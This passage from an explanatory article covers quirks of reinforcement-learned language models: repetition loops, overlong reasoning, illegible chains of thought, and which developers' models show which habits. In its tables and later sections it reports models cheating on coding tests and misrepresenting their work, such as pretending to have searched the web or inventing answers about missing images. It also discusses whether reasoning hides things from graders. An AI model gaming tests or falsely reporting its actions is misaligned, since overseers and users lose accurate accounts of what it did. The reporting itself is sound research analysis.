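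When the team instead picked tokens at random in proportion to GPT-2's probabilities, only 0.22 percent of the texts got stuck. So the loops came from greedy decoding, which turned every slight preference into a certainty, and not from GPT-2 having learned that people write in loops. But random picking often made the text drift into nonsense, so the team used nucleus sampling, which picks at random but leaves out the least likely tokens. Only 0.36 percent of those texts got stuck.

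Choosing the most likely word leads to repetition partly because people rarely keep choosing the most likely word for long. The geometric mean of the probabilities GPT-2 assigned to tokens was about 8 percent for human text and about 67 percent for its own greedy text. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so a text made entirely of predictable words is unlike what people write.

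Each time a phrase was repeated, GPT-2 also gave a higher probability to repeating it again. The pattern held for nearly every phrase tested, including random ones. This makes some sense for a text predictor, because a document that has already repeated a line several times may well be a song or a faulty web page. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found a strong correlation, across five datasets, between the amount of repetition in a model's training text and the amount in its output.

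### Looping in reasoning models

Later chatbots looped much less, but the problem came back with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times. With a looser threshold of 10 tokens and 10 appearances, nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression.

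They ran each model at several temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the program picks tokens, and a temperature of zero means greedy decoding. These are some of the looping rates at zero:

| Comparison | More looping | Less looping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 76% (1.5 billion parameters) | 37% (32 billion) |
| A student model and its teacher | 30% (OpenThinker3-1.5B) | 4% (QwQ-32B) |
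| The same student on different problems | 51% (hardest third) | 13% (easiest third) |

The second row is the most informative. OpenThinker3's developers trained it to imitate reasoning written by QwQ, but it loops more often than QwQ does. If it had learned QwQ's probabilities exactly, it would loop just as rarely. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a main cause of looping. Since OpenThinker3 learned by imitation, RL did not cause its additional looping.

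Higher temperatures removed most of the loops, and most developers recommend running these models with some randomness, so ordinary users would see far less looping than the table shows. But the students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore regard temperature as a stopgap, because it helps a model get out of a loop but does not make it better at finding the next step.

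One problem was to find the probability that a certain letter appears in the last of six two-letter words. OpenThinker3 counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order, and never stopped. The researchers cut the response off where the final loop began and had each model continue it five times. OpenThinker3, the student model, looped every time, while QwQ never did. On another problem, they gave QwQ a response that was already deep in a loop, and it got stuck in all five attempts. A model can therefore continue a loop that is already in its context, even if it would not have started one.

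### How imitation can make repetition the likeliest choice

Pipis and colleagues prove a simple result about how a student can come to loop when its teacher does not. Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher takes the correct next step 70 percent of the time and restates an earlier fact the other 30 percent. The correct step differs from problem to problem. There are five equally common types of problem, and the student cannot tell them apart, so it has to use the same probabilities for all of them. Let q₀ be its probability of restating the fact and q₁ to q₅ its probabilities for the five possible steps. Its average penalty in training is

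−0.3 × log q₀ − (0.7/5) × (log q₁ + log q₂ + log q₃ + log q₄ + log q₅)

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the penalty is lowest when each one equals the weight in front of its logarithm. The student therefore gives 0.14 to each of the five steps and 0.3 to the restatement. In general, if the teacher repeats itself with probability p and the student can't tell n steps apart, each step gets (1 − p)/n and the repetition keeps p.

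The teacher's most likely choice was the correct step, at 70 percent, but the student's is the restatement, at only 30 percent. Under greedy decoding, the student restates the fact, returns to the same point and restates it again. With p = 0.3, three confusable steps are enough to cause this, because each gets 0.7/3, or about 0.23, which is less than 0.3.

Temperature changes the outcome by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the student faces the same probabilities each time it returns, its chances are as follows:

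| Temperature | Chance of repeating | Chance of ten repetitions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.06% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 35% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

A real model's context includes its earlier repetitions, which might help it escape a loop. To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained a small network from scratch to navigate mazes with five branches. The example routes moved toward the goal 70 percent of the time and returned to the start 30 percent of the time. Under greedy decoding, the network went back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.5 percent of mazes, compared with the 20 percent expected from picking a branch at random. When the branches were shorter, which made the right one easier to learn, the loops disappeared.

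The team also found loops where no step was hard to learn. In another version of the maze, the example routes took branches at random. The network learned nearly equal probabilities but slightly favored certain branches, usually the same ones each time it returned. With greedy decoding, it then took its most probable branch about 12 times in an average maze. On a divisibility problem, OpenThinker3 similarly reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times.

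In the proof, the student learns to go back at exactly the teacher's rate, 30 percent, but fails to learn the harder skill that made this habit harmless in the teacher. This can happen without the model losing anything it learned in pretraining. Real reasoning is much messier than a maze, and the researchers do not claim to have traced every loop in a real model to one of these causes.

### Loops of digits and loops of sentences

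Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, compared base models, ordinary chat models and reasoning models. They wrote 700 problems that tend to cause loops, including long division to hundreds of decimal places and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They distinguished numerical loops, in which a model repeats a string of digits, from statement loops, in which it repeats one or more sentences. They counted a run of repeated digits as a loop only if it was longer than 500 digits, because no problem required more than that.

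| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 20.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 19.1% | 37.1% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with a simple return to the base model. Numerical loops were about as common before reasoning training as after it, so they had never gone away. Statement loops were rare in the base models, so reasoning training must have introduced them or made them much more common.

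A base model also has fewer opportunities for statement loops, because it seldom writes pages of self-checking. This still supports the same conclusion, because reasoning training teaches a model to write those pages. Pipis and colleagues give a similar reason why many chat models loop less than reasoning models built from the same base: the text that chat models imitate contains less restating and backtracking, so a learning error has less of it to amplify.

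Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, while Duan and colleagues report no significant link between model size and looping. Separating the two kinds of loop resolves much of this apparent disagreement. From the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model to the 14- and 32-billion ones, statement loops fell from 10.4 to 5.4 to 4.3 percent, but numerical loops rose from 18.9 to 22.0 to 26.4 percent, so the totals hardly changed. If statement loops come from steps that are hard for a model to learn, larger models should have fewer of them, as these did.

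Statement loops also start differently. Before a model repeats itself word for word, it usually restates the same ideas in different words, and begins many sentences with "Wait" or "But". A detector that Duan and colleagues trained on the models' internal activity caught 64 to 76 percent of statement loops before the exact repetition began, typically about 40 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of normal responses. Once the exact repetition started, the models gave each next token a probability of almost 1, much as GPT-2 did. It therefore seems that difficulty with the problem starts a statement loop and the old feedback effect keeps it going.

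Random sampling may also be less effective at stopping a model from repeating the same idea in different words. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counted how many failed AIME attempts kept returning to an approach the model had already ruled out. For the smallest Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning, the share was 83 percent with greedy decoding and still 48 percent with nucleus sampling.

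Experiments on Google's Gemma 4 models provide more evidence that exact repetition and endless self-correction are separate problems. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked the models for long factual lists. In one response, the smallest model got most of the first 47 constellations right and then gave "Volans" for all 41 remaining entries. The team altered a few components inside each model, and on new prompts the number of looping responses fell from 46 to 12 out of 384. But when they let the two larger models write for longer, in many of the remaining failures the model used thousands of tokens correcting and recorrecting a fact that it could not recall, even with the alterations.

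Exact repetition also depends on what a model is writing. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) found that under default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in none of its responses when prompted for prose but in 21 percent when prompted for structured output, such as lists or data files. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 7 percent for prose and 16 percent for structured output. A list has the same pattern on every line, so even writing one correctly involves some repetition.

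### Overlong reasoning

Most overlong reasoning reaches an answer. The model solves the problem, expresses doubt about the solution, checks it by another method and perhaps starts over. Researchers call this overthinking. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites an analysis in which suppressing checks that only confirmed earlier work shortened the reasoning by about a fifth. Such checks rarely caught an error. Extra reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

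A reward that scores only the final answer does nothing to discourage this. Checking also helps on some hard problems, so part of the increase in length during RL is useful. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another cause of the increase in the arithmetic of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used.

In the version that Liu and colleagues analyze, GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the attempt's length, so each token receives

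advantage / number of tokens in the attempt

Suppose again that 4 of 16 attempts are correct, which gives each wrong attempt an advantage of about −0.58. One wrong attempt has 200 tokens and another has 2,000. Dividing by length gives each token in the short attempt −0.0029 and each token in the long one −0.00029. If the long attempt is full of phrases like "wait, let me check that again", training discourages each token in those phrases a tenth as strongly as each token in the short attempt. Without the division, every token in both attempts would receive the same penalty.

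The bias reverses for correct attempts. With an advantage of +1.73, each token receives about 0.0087 in a 200-token solution but 0.00087 in a 2,000-token one, so training favors short correct answers. The overall effect therefore depends on how often the model succeeds. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training problems push a model toward longer answers until it can solve most of them. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the two effects roughly balance in GRPO, which would make the bias fairly unimportant there, but it finds a stronger bias in a related method.

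Liu and colleagues tested their explanation by training a small Qwen base model on competition mathematics with and without the division. Responses grew longer in both runs as the model improved. With the division, they kept growing even after improvement slowed. Without it, the growth leveled off and wrong answers became substantially shorter, while accuracy held up. The team also removed a second term, which divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer responses than one trained only on correct answers, which provides some independent support.

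This part of overthinking is close to a reward artifact, although the fault is in how training applies the reward rather than in the reward itself. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked of an older RL method divided by length, contrary to the method's published formula. Models from different developers could therefore have become long-winded because the developers used similar code. The bias is easy to remove, and *λ-GRPO* (2025) notes that the DAPO system weights every token equally instead.

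The base model used the wording of the self-checks before RL made it frequent. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero. Some of its solutions already contained "Aha!" and "wait", and one includes the line "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking." Some of this wording may come from answers by OpenAI's models that DeepSeek found in its pretraining data. R1-Zero's responses with such reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

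### Does looping grow with more RL?

The best figures on successive training stages come from Liquid AI, a company that makes small models for phones and laptops. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* gives the share of responses that looped after each stage, on a set of representative prompts:

| Stage just completed | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| Midtraining | 15.74% |
| SFT | 14.98% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 4.32% |
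| RL | 0.36% |

Looping was most common before any RL and rarest at the end. Because the RL stage included a penalty for repeated phrases, the last drop shows that a developer can add RL and get less looping, but not that RL reduces looping by itself. That is still the opposite of what prior erosion predicts. Without such a penalty, RL may make little difference. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43 percent of its AIME responses at temperature zero, and a version with a small amount of additional RL looped in 45 percent. Pipis and colleagues think, but have not tested, that heavier RL could cause loops in the same way as imitation, since it trains a model on the best of its own attempts, which may be better than anything it can reliably learn to produce.

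Developers still treat loops as a problem to fix before RL. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes finding the token where each loop begins and training the model to prefer a different one. This reduced looping on hard problems from 10.2 to 1.4 percent in an early version of a larger model. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic-centered models with up to 375 billion parameters, describes using the method on all of them between SFT and RL.

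The original text predictor therefore explains only part of the trouble. Numerical loops come from its old tendency to fall into repetition, as does the feedback that makes any loop hard to leave. The same feedback probably prolonged the repetition in o3 and Gemini. Imperfect learning is the best explanation for why small reasoning models start looping over sentences, and it also lengthens their reasoning when they escape the loops. Reward design explains some of the remaining length, since RL rewarded correct answers without penalizing extra words and, in some versions, penalized long failures too lightly.

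## Do models from different developers show the same quirks?

Repetition loops have appeared in models from Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and Liquid AI, but the odd uses of "marinade" and "illusions" are known mainly from OpenAI's reasoning models. The difference matters because, if RL erodes the prior from pretraining, similar strangeness should appear wherever developers use a lot of RL, while a reward artifact should appear only where developers share the reward or data behind it.

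Shared quirks are hard to interpret because developers may also use the same rewards, such as one for passing software tests. A heavily trained model that lacks a quirk is more informative, because it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce that quirk. This inference fails if the developer trained the quirk away, and much of the debate over readable reasoning is about whether developers have done so.

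### Which quirks are shared?

In the table, "measured" means someone counted or scored the behavior, and "anecdotal" means people have described it without giving a rate. A behavior labeled "unknown" may still occur. Open-weight models are ones anyone can download.

| Quirk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | DeepSeek | Other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-read reasoning | Measured: odd words very common in o3 | Measured: low | Anecdotal: rare | Measured: low in R1. Anecdotal: common in R1-Zero | Measured but disputed in QwQ. Anecdotal: rare in others |
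| Mixed languages in reasoning | Measured: GPT-5.3-Codex | Unknown | Unknown | Measured in a small model. Anecdotal in R1-Zero | Anecdotal: QwQ |
| Overused words in answers | Measured: "goblin" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Measured: Llama 3.2 |
| Invented actions | Measured: o3 | Anecdotal: the shopkeeper Claudius | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Self-insults after failure | Measured: under 1% | Measured: under 1% | Measured: over 70% in Gemma 3 27B | Unknown | Measured: under 1% in Qwen, higher in one Phi model |
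| Cheating on coding tests | Measured: common | Measured: common | Unknown | Unknown | Measured: present in Qwen3-Coder |
| Repetition loops | Anecdotal: o3 | Unknown | Measured: Gemma 4 | Measured in small models trained on R1's reasoning | Measured: Qwen3, Phi-4-reasoning |

Most rows combine results from different tests, so they show which developers' models have a quirk but not whose models have it worst. The row on self-insults is the main exception, because one team gave nearly all of those models the same tasks. *Claude Opus 4.6*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests, reports a cheating rate of 45 percent on coding tasks when the prompt did not warn the model against cheating. Apollo Research found that 0.55 percent of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, and many of these foreign words made sense in the surrounding English sentences.

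Cheating and looping are the most widely shared quirks. Cheating directly earns reward wherever the tests have a weakness, and models can pick up looping through imitation alone. The most distinctive habits, o3's vocabulary and the self-insults of Google's models, each seem concentrated in one developer's models. That pattern fits the reward-artifact explanation better than prior erosion, which predicts that models from different developers will share the strangest behavior. But the concentration may partly reflect where people looked, since outsiders have studied OpenAI's models more closely than most and so many cells are unknown.

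### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek described what it changed between its two models, which makes them useful to compare. It gave R1-Zero no worked examples to imitate because it suspected human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The resulting reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read.

To make R1 readable, DeepSeek started with R1-Zero's output. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the team collected thousands of reasoning problems, had R1-Zero attempt each one several times, and kept the attempts that were correct and readable. The team filtered out repetition and mixed languages, then had another model, DeepSeek-V3, polish the rest and translate the reasoning into the language of the question. The base model learned to imitate these examples before any RL. During RL, the team added the language-consistency reward, which equals the share of words in the target language.

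This reward can have a strong effect even when a model rarely mixes languages. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem are correct and earn the same format reward, but 15 are entirely in English and one is 95 percent English. Only their language rewards differ, and DeepSeek's method divides each attempt's difference from the group average by the spread within the group. The mixed attempt gets an advantage of about −3.87, and would get the same if only 60 percent of its words were English. Correctness matters more on harder problems, since a correct answer with 90 percent English words earns 1.9 and a wrong answer entirely in English earns 1.

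Readability still needed work after this stage. When DeepSeek gathered about 600,000 reasoning examples from the new model for another round of imitation, it found some of the output chaotic, and it removed examples with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The scores at each stage are mixed:

| Stage | AIME 2024 (math) | CNMO 2024 (math) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
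|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| Base model after imitating the readable examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% |
| After RL with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

R1 did much better than R1-Zero at programming but worse on one of the two mathematics competitions and on science questions. Making R1 more readable may have lowered those scores, but its training data and RL also differed from R1-Zero's, so comparing the finished models cannot show how large that effect was.

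DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rather than on R1. With the reward, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. The often-repeated claim that readable reasoning made R1 slightly worse is therefore based on one small model and one kind of task.

In the same experiment, the small model began from the same readable examples as R1. Its reasoning stayed in a consistent language throughout RL when training included the language reward, but became less consistent over time without it. This decline is one of the clearest cases of outcome-based RL gradually weakening a habit of human writing, since most people finish a problem in the language they started in. The erosion is mild, though, because both languages came from pretraining and a bilingual reader could follow the result.

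### Is o3 an outlier?

nostalgebraist and 1a3orn think o3 is a poor guide to what RL does in general. nostalgebraist has read reasoning from models by Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and several other companies, and found all of it much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably had much more RL. If heavy RL usually led to something like o3's vocabulary, at least one of them should have reached it through a simple training method whose developer did not care much about readability.

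1a3orn adds that o3 and the early GPT-5 models should not count as separate cases, because OpenAI may have trained the later models on o3's reasoning. If so, the later models inherited odd words such as "marinade" from o3.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a study of 14 models, once seemed to provide independent evidence for the other side. It reported that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into their reasoning, while Claude models were notably more readable. A language model scored R1's reasoning in three responses to each of 100 difficult science questions, giving higher scores to less readable text.

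The R1 result is the one that nostalgebraist put in doubt by switching to another host. The figures in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* show how much that changed:

| R1's host | Average illegibility | Fully correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 4.3 | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Repeat | 2.3 | 40.5% | 28.8% |

No response in the repeat scored above 5. The accuracy figures suggest that the original setup was the faulty one. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least readable, 78 percent of the original answers were wrong, against 48 percent in the repeat. If R1 had needed the gibberish to reason well, the more readable repeat should have been less accurate.

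The study's author conceded that the setup was faulty and reported feedback that the scoring model had sometimes marked down text that was merely hard to follow. R1-Zero's score of 4.59 on the same scale may have similar problems. nostalgebraist pointed out that the original figures are also hard to trust because they put R1-Zero only slightly above R1, which would mean that DeepSeek's efforts to make R1 readable achieved very little.

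### Schoen's reply

Schoen argues that meanings drift under outcome-based RL unless a developer prevents it, so Claude's readable reasoning needs an explanation. Schoen thinks the most likely explanation is that Anthropic trained the reasoning text, intentionally or not. It could have used a reward, or had new models imitate the readable reasoning of earlier ones. Other developers may have done the same without disclosing it, so their models cannot show what happens without such training.

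Schoen also has evidence from outside OpenAI. According to Meta's report on CWM, an open coding model, gibberish becomes less common early in RL because it usually lowers the reward, but it can become more common later, when some attempts that contain it succeed and training reinforces them. nostalgebraist accepted this as some evidence that RL can reinforce gibberish, but did not think it explained why some companies' models are so much more readable than others'.

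nostalgebraist's main objection is to the logic of Schoen's position. If a model's reasoning is unreadable, Schoen counts it as evidence of drift. If it is readable, the developer must have done something to keep it that way, or nobody can rule that out. Schoen had treated R1 in both ways, first citing its unreadable reasoning and later explaining its readable reasoning by DeepSeek's extra training. nostalgebraist asked which observations would count against such a view. If the answer was none, then both sides should stop arguing from particular models.

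Schoen's view does rule something out. It would be in trouble if a model had a great deal of outcome-based RL, no training of its reasoning text at any stage, and readable reasoning at the end. The difficulty is finding such a model. To use invented numbers, suppose that without countermeasures a heavily trained model has a 90 percent chance of becoming hard to read on Schoen's view and a 20 percent chance on nostalgebraist's. Let c be the probability that a developer used countermeasures, and assume that they always work. The chance of readable reasoning is then

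Schoen: c + 0.1 × (1 − c)

nostalgebraist: c + 0.8 × (1 − c)

| c | Readable on Schoen's view | Readable on nostalgebraist's view | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| 30% | 37% | 86% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 91% | 98% | 1.08 |

If ten readable models were independent, they would favor nostalgebraist's view by a factor of about 4,600 when c is 30 percent, but only about 2 when c is 90 percent. One readable model known to have had no countermeasures would favor it by a factor of 8. Because the two researchers disagree about c, they can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same readable models.

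R1-Zero is the closest public example of a model trained without countermeasures. DeepSeek found its reasoning hard to read, but DeepSeek's main specific complaint was about mixed languages rather than words with private meanings, and nostalgebraist recalls the reasoning as much easier to read than o3's. R1-Zero therefore supports a moderate version of Schoen's claim, that outcome-based RL alone makes reasoning harder to read, but it gives little reason to expect that such training would produce a vocabulary like o3's.

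### When did rewards reach Claude's reasoning?

Claude could have been a second example, but the Claude 4.5 models' reasoning stayed as readable as their predecessors'. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic said it had stopped directly rewarding the reasoning text with these models, though before RL it still trained them to imitate reasoning from earlier models. nostalgebraist took this as a sign that a model that starts RL with readable reasoning tends to keep it.

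Later disclosures weakened that case for the models that followed. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic stated that it does not train against monitoring of the reasoning text, with two exceptions. It had filtered some of the imitation data using tools with access to the reasoning, and a technical error had given the programs that compute rewards access to it during RL. Redwood Research also lists two earlier incidents.

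| Model | Known exposure of the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Exposed to oversight in training, apparently because the company's priorities were unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | An error in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training, in addition to the error below |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | The error later found in Mythos Preview, share not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% of RL episodes |
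| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% of RL episodes |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's August 2026 report, as summarized by the brokerage Webull. Webull also says that new controls are meant to reduce the share below 0.1 percent.

These disclosures show that Claude is not a clean test of RL without pressure on the reasoning, but they don't establish that the pressure made its reasoning readable. In Mythos Preview, the error affected only operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases a preference model received the reasoning as input, so reasoning that sounded better could have earned a higher reward. In others, the program that computed the reward may not have used it. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how the model reasons.

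nostalgebraist also questioned the direction of the effect. By Schoen's own account, training o3's reasoning by imitation had produced more filler. It isn't obvious that accidentally showing some reasoning to a grader would do more for readability. Schoen replied that these are different kinds of pressure, and that rewarding reasoning for sounding helpful and harmless is well known to make it hide things.

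Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects the accidents were not the main influence on Claude's reasoning. Claude does not sharply separate its thinking from its answers and sometimes thinks in the answer itself, so rewards for good answers may also shape the thinking. The same kind of spillover spread mentions of goblins beyond the Nerdy personality. Greenblatt also thinks Claude's reasoning leaves out more than that of OpenAI's models. If so, polished English is weak evidence that a model still thinks the way people write, because the reasoning may be written for an audience.

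In one test, Anthropic's researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This suggests that, at least in mathematics, the exact wording of the reasoning did not carry information that an ordinary reader would miss.

OpenAI's recent models are not clean examples either, because graders could see the models' reasoning during some of their RL training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood had earlier praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this problem.

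### Countermeasure or good start?

Schoen and nostalgebraist sometimes describe the same event differently. When a developer trains a new model to imitate an older model's readable reasoning, Schoen counts this as pressure on the reasoning, while nostalgebraist counts it as a good starting point for RL. How long the effect lasts is what matters for prior erosion. If the readable reasoning survives a lot of later RL without further help, RL does little to erode it, but if it fades, the developer has only delayed the erosion.

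DeepSeek's small model is a direct test of this. Although it had first learned to imitate readable examples in a consistent language, it mixed languages more and more once RL began. That result supports Schoen, but only on language mixing, and in a model far smaller than o3 or Claude. A model could switch languages more often and still use every word in its usual sense.

### What would a fair comparison hold fixed?

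Models from different developers differ in too many ways for the readable ones to settle the matter, and they are also not fully independent. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers have said R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs. However, R1's base model was trained on web pages containing many answers by OpenAI's models. Other open models learned to reason largely by imitating R1 or QwQ. Ten readable models might therefore represent only two or three independent attempts at RL, which would make the factor of 4,600 above far too large.

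Outsiders also see different kinds of evidence from each company. o3's reputation rests on published excerpts and on counts from researchers with special access. Anthropic said it summarized only about 5 percent of Claude 4's thought processes, which left most of them open to inspection. The raw text of open-weight models is available, but a bad host can produce gibberish that the developer's own setup would not, as happened with R1. The randomness setting also affects the output.

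A fair comparison would vary only the pressure on the reasoning text, and keep the base model, imitation data, tasks, number of RL steps and length limits the same. Researchers would score the raw reasoning on the same questions, check whether the answers were correct, and have people confirm some of the scores. For the commercial models, a more practical step would be for developers to release reasoning from several RL checkpoints, along with a record of what each reward took as input. OpenAI has released a little of this for o3. Similar samples from Claude and Gemini would show whether their reasoning was ever as strange as o3's.

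## How quickly did the quirks disappear from later models, and what does that show?

Successive models from one company are easier to compare than models from different companies, because they share much of their data, tools and staff. If RL unavoidably erodes what models learn from human text, their quirks should persist or worsen as the company trains each new model harder. Some quirks became much rarer within months, but others came back, and METR recorded its highest rate of cheating more than a year after o3.

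A quirk can become rarer even though its cause remains, depending on what the developer changes. An instruction in the prompt leaves the network unchanged, while filtering a dataset or changing a reward affects what the next model learns. A developer can also change only what people see, as OpenAI does by showing users a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI doesn't publish how much RL each model received, but it is reasonable to assume that the amount kept growing, given how quickly the models improved at hard tasks.

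### False claims after o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI describes giving the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting this. Some coding tasks needed a network connection or hardware that the model didn't have. In other tasks, the web browser returned errors, or the user asked about a missing image. The fix therefore changed the reward, so that the model got credit for reporting failure honestly.

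The table shows how often OpenAI classified responses as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025). OpenAI may have changed the tests between the two sets of figures, so comparing o3 with GPT-5, and GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2, is safer than comparing all four.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
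|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Missing image, loose answer format | 87% (format not specified) | 9% (format not specified) | 34.1% | 54% |
| Missing image, strict answer format | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |

GPT-5 did better than o3 on every test and made fewer factual errors. In typical ChatGPT conversations with web browsing, OpenAI found 78 percent fewer responses with a major factual error from GPT-5 than from o3. The improvement was much smaller on SimpleQA's short questions without web access, where GPT-5 answered falsely 40 percent of the time and o3 46 percent. GPT-5 declined to answer only about 5 percent of these exam-like questions, so it still usually guessed when it lacked the answer.

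GPT-5.1 then deceived users more often than o3 had. In a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI traces most of this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator and then behave as if it had searched the web. If this trick made up more than half of the deceptive responses, all other kinds together came to less than 3.9 percent of traffic. A month later, deceptive responses of all kinds made up 1.6 percent of GPT-5.2's traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) still lists the trick among the behaviors checked before release. A general effect of RL would be unlikely to appear in one model and mostly vanish from the next, so this is one of the clearest reward artifacts after the goblins.

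GPT-5.2 had a different problem. When a question about a missing image demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, the model nearly always made up an answer. OpenAI explains that the model put obeying the format ahead of admitting that it had no image. That only partly explains the problem, because the rate of made-up answers also rose by 20 percentage points when the format was loose. Still, it shows how a fix can fail even when no one has removed it. Training had taught the model both to admit failure and to follow instructions to the letter, and the second habit could override the first.

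By September 2026, false claims were rarer again. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra misrepresented its work on coding tasks a quarter as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was a tenth as likely to leave out that its search tool was unavailable. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also describes a test for misleading claims about what the model can do, which are similar to o3's claim to own a laptop. Astra made such claims about a third as often as Sol.

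OpenAI ran the coding and search tests without a prompt that its products use to discourage this kind of deception, so the improvement is in the trained model. But OpenAI was using that prompt in its products 17 months after o3, so it was not relying on training alone.

### Odd words, mixed languages and goblins

It is harder to tell whether o3's vocabulary persisted, because the word counts that made it famous don't cover o3's successors. One person who has read many of these transcripts found GPT-5.1's reasoning less weird and more like Claude's. In a short excerpt that OpenAI published in 2026, GPT-5.5 works on a physics question in clipped notes such as "Need solve" and doesn't use "marinade" or "illusions". OpenAI has not announced a fix for these words. It may have changed a reward, trained later models on more readable examples, or had better luck.

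Language mixing, by contrast, increased. Apollo Research measured 0.55 percent non-Latin tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5 and 0.012 percent for a version of GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. The foreign words were more common when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops, so looping had not disappeared from OpenAI's models by then either.

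Schoen cites GPT-5.3-Codex against those who explain each strange model by a flaw in its own training. Schoen argues that such explanations can fit any new oddity after the fact but could not have predicted this one. That complaint is fair, but a simple version of prior erosion would not have predicted the oddity either, because the rate fell slightly from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 before it jumped. DeepSeek's experiment with a language reward suggests a more specific explanation, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked some restraint that the other models had, though OpenAI has not said whether it did.

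OpenAI had to use different repairs for the goblin habit in different models. For GPT-5.5, it added an instruction to Codex (also described in The Deep Feed, 2026), but the habit remained in the network. For later models, removing the reward and filtering the training data should prevent the habit from forming. Counting mentions of goblins in the output of GPT-5.6 or GPT-6, with no instruction about creatures in the prompt, would test this.

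### Claude's special-casing and Gemini's self-insults

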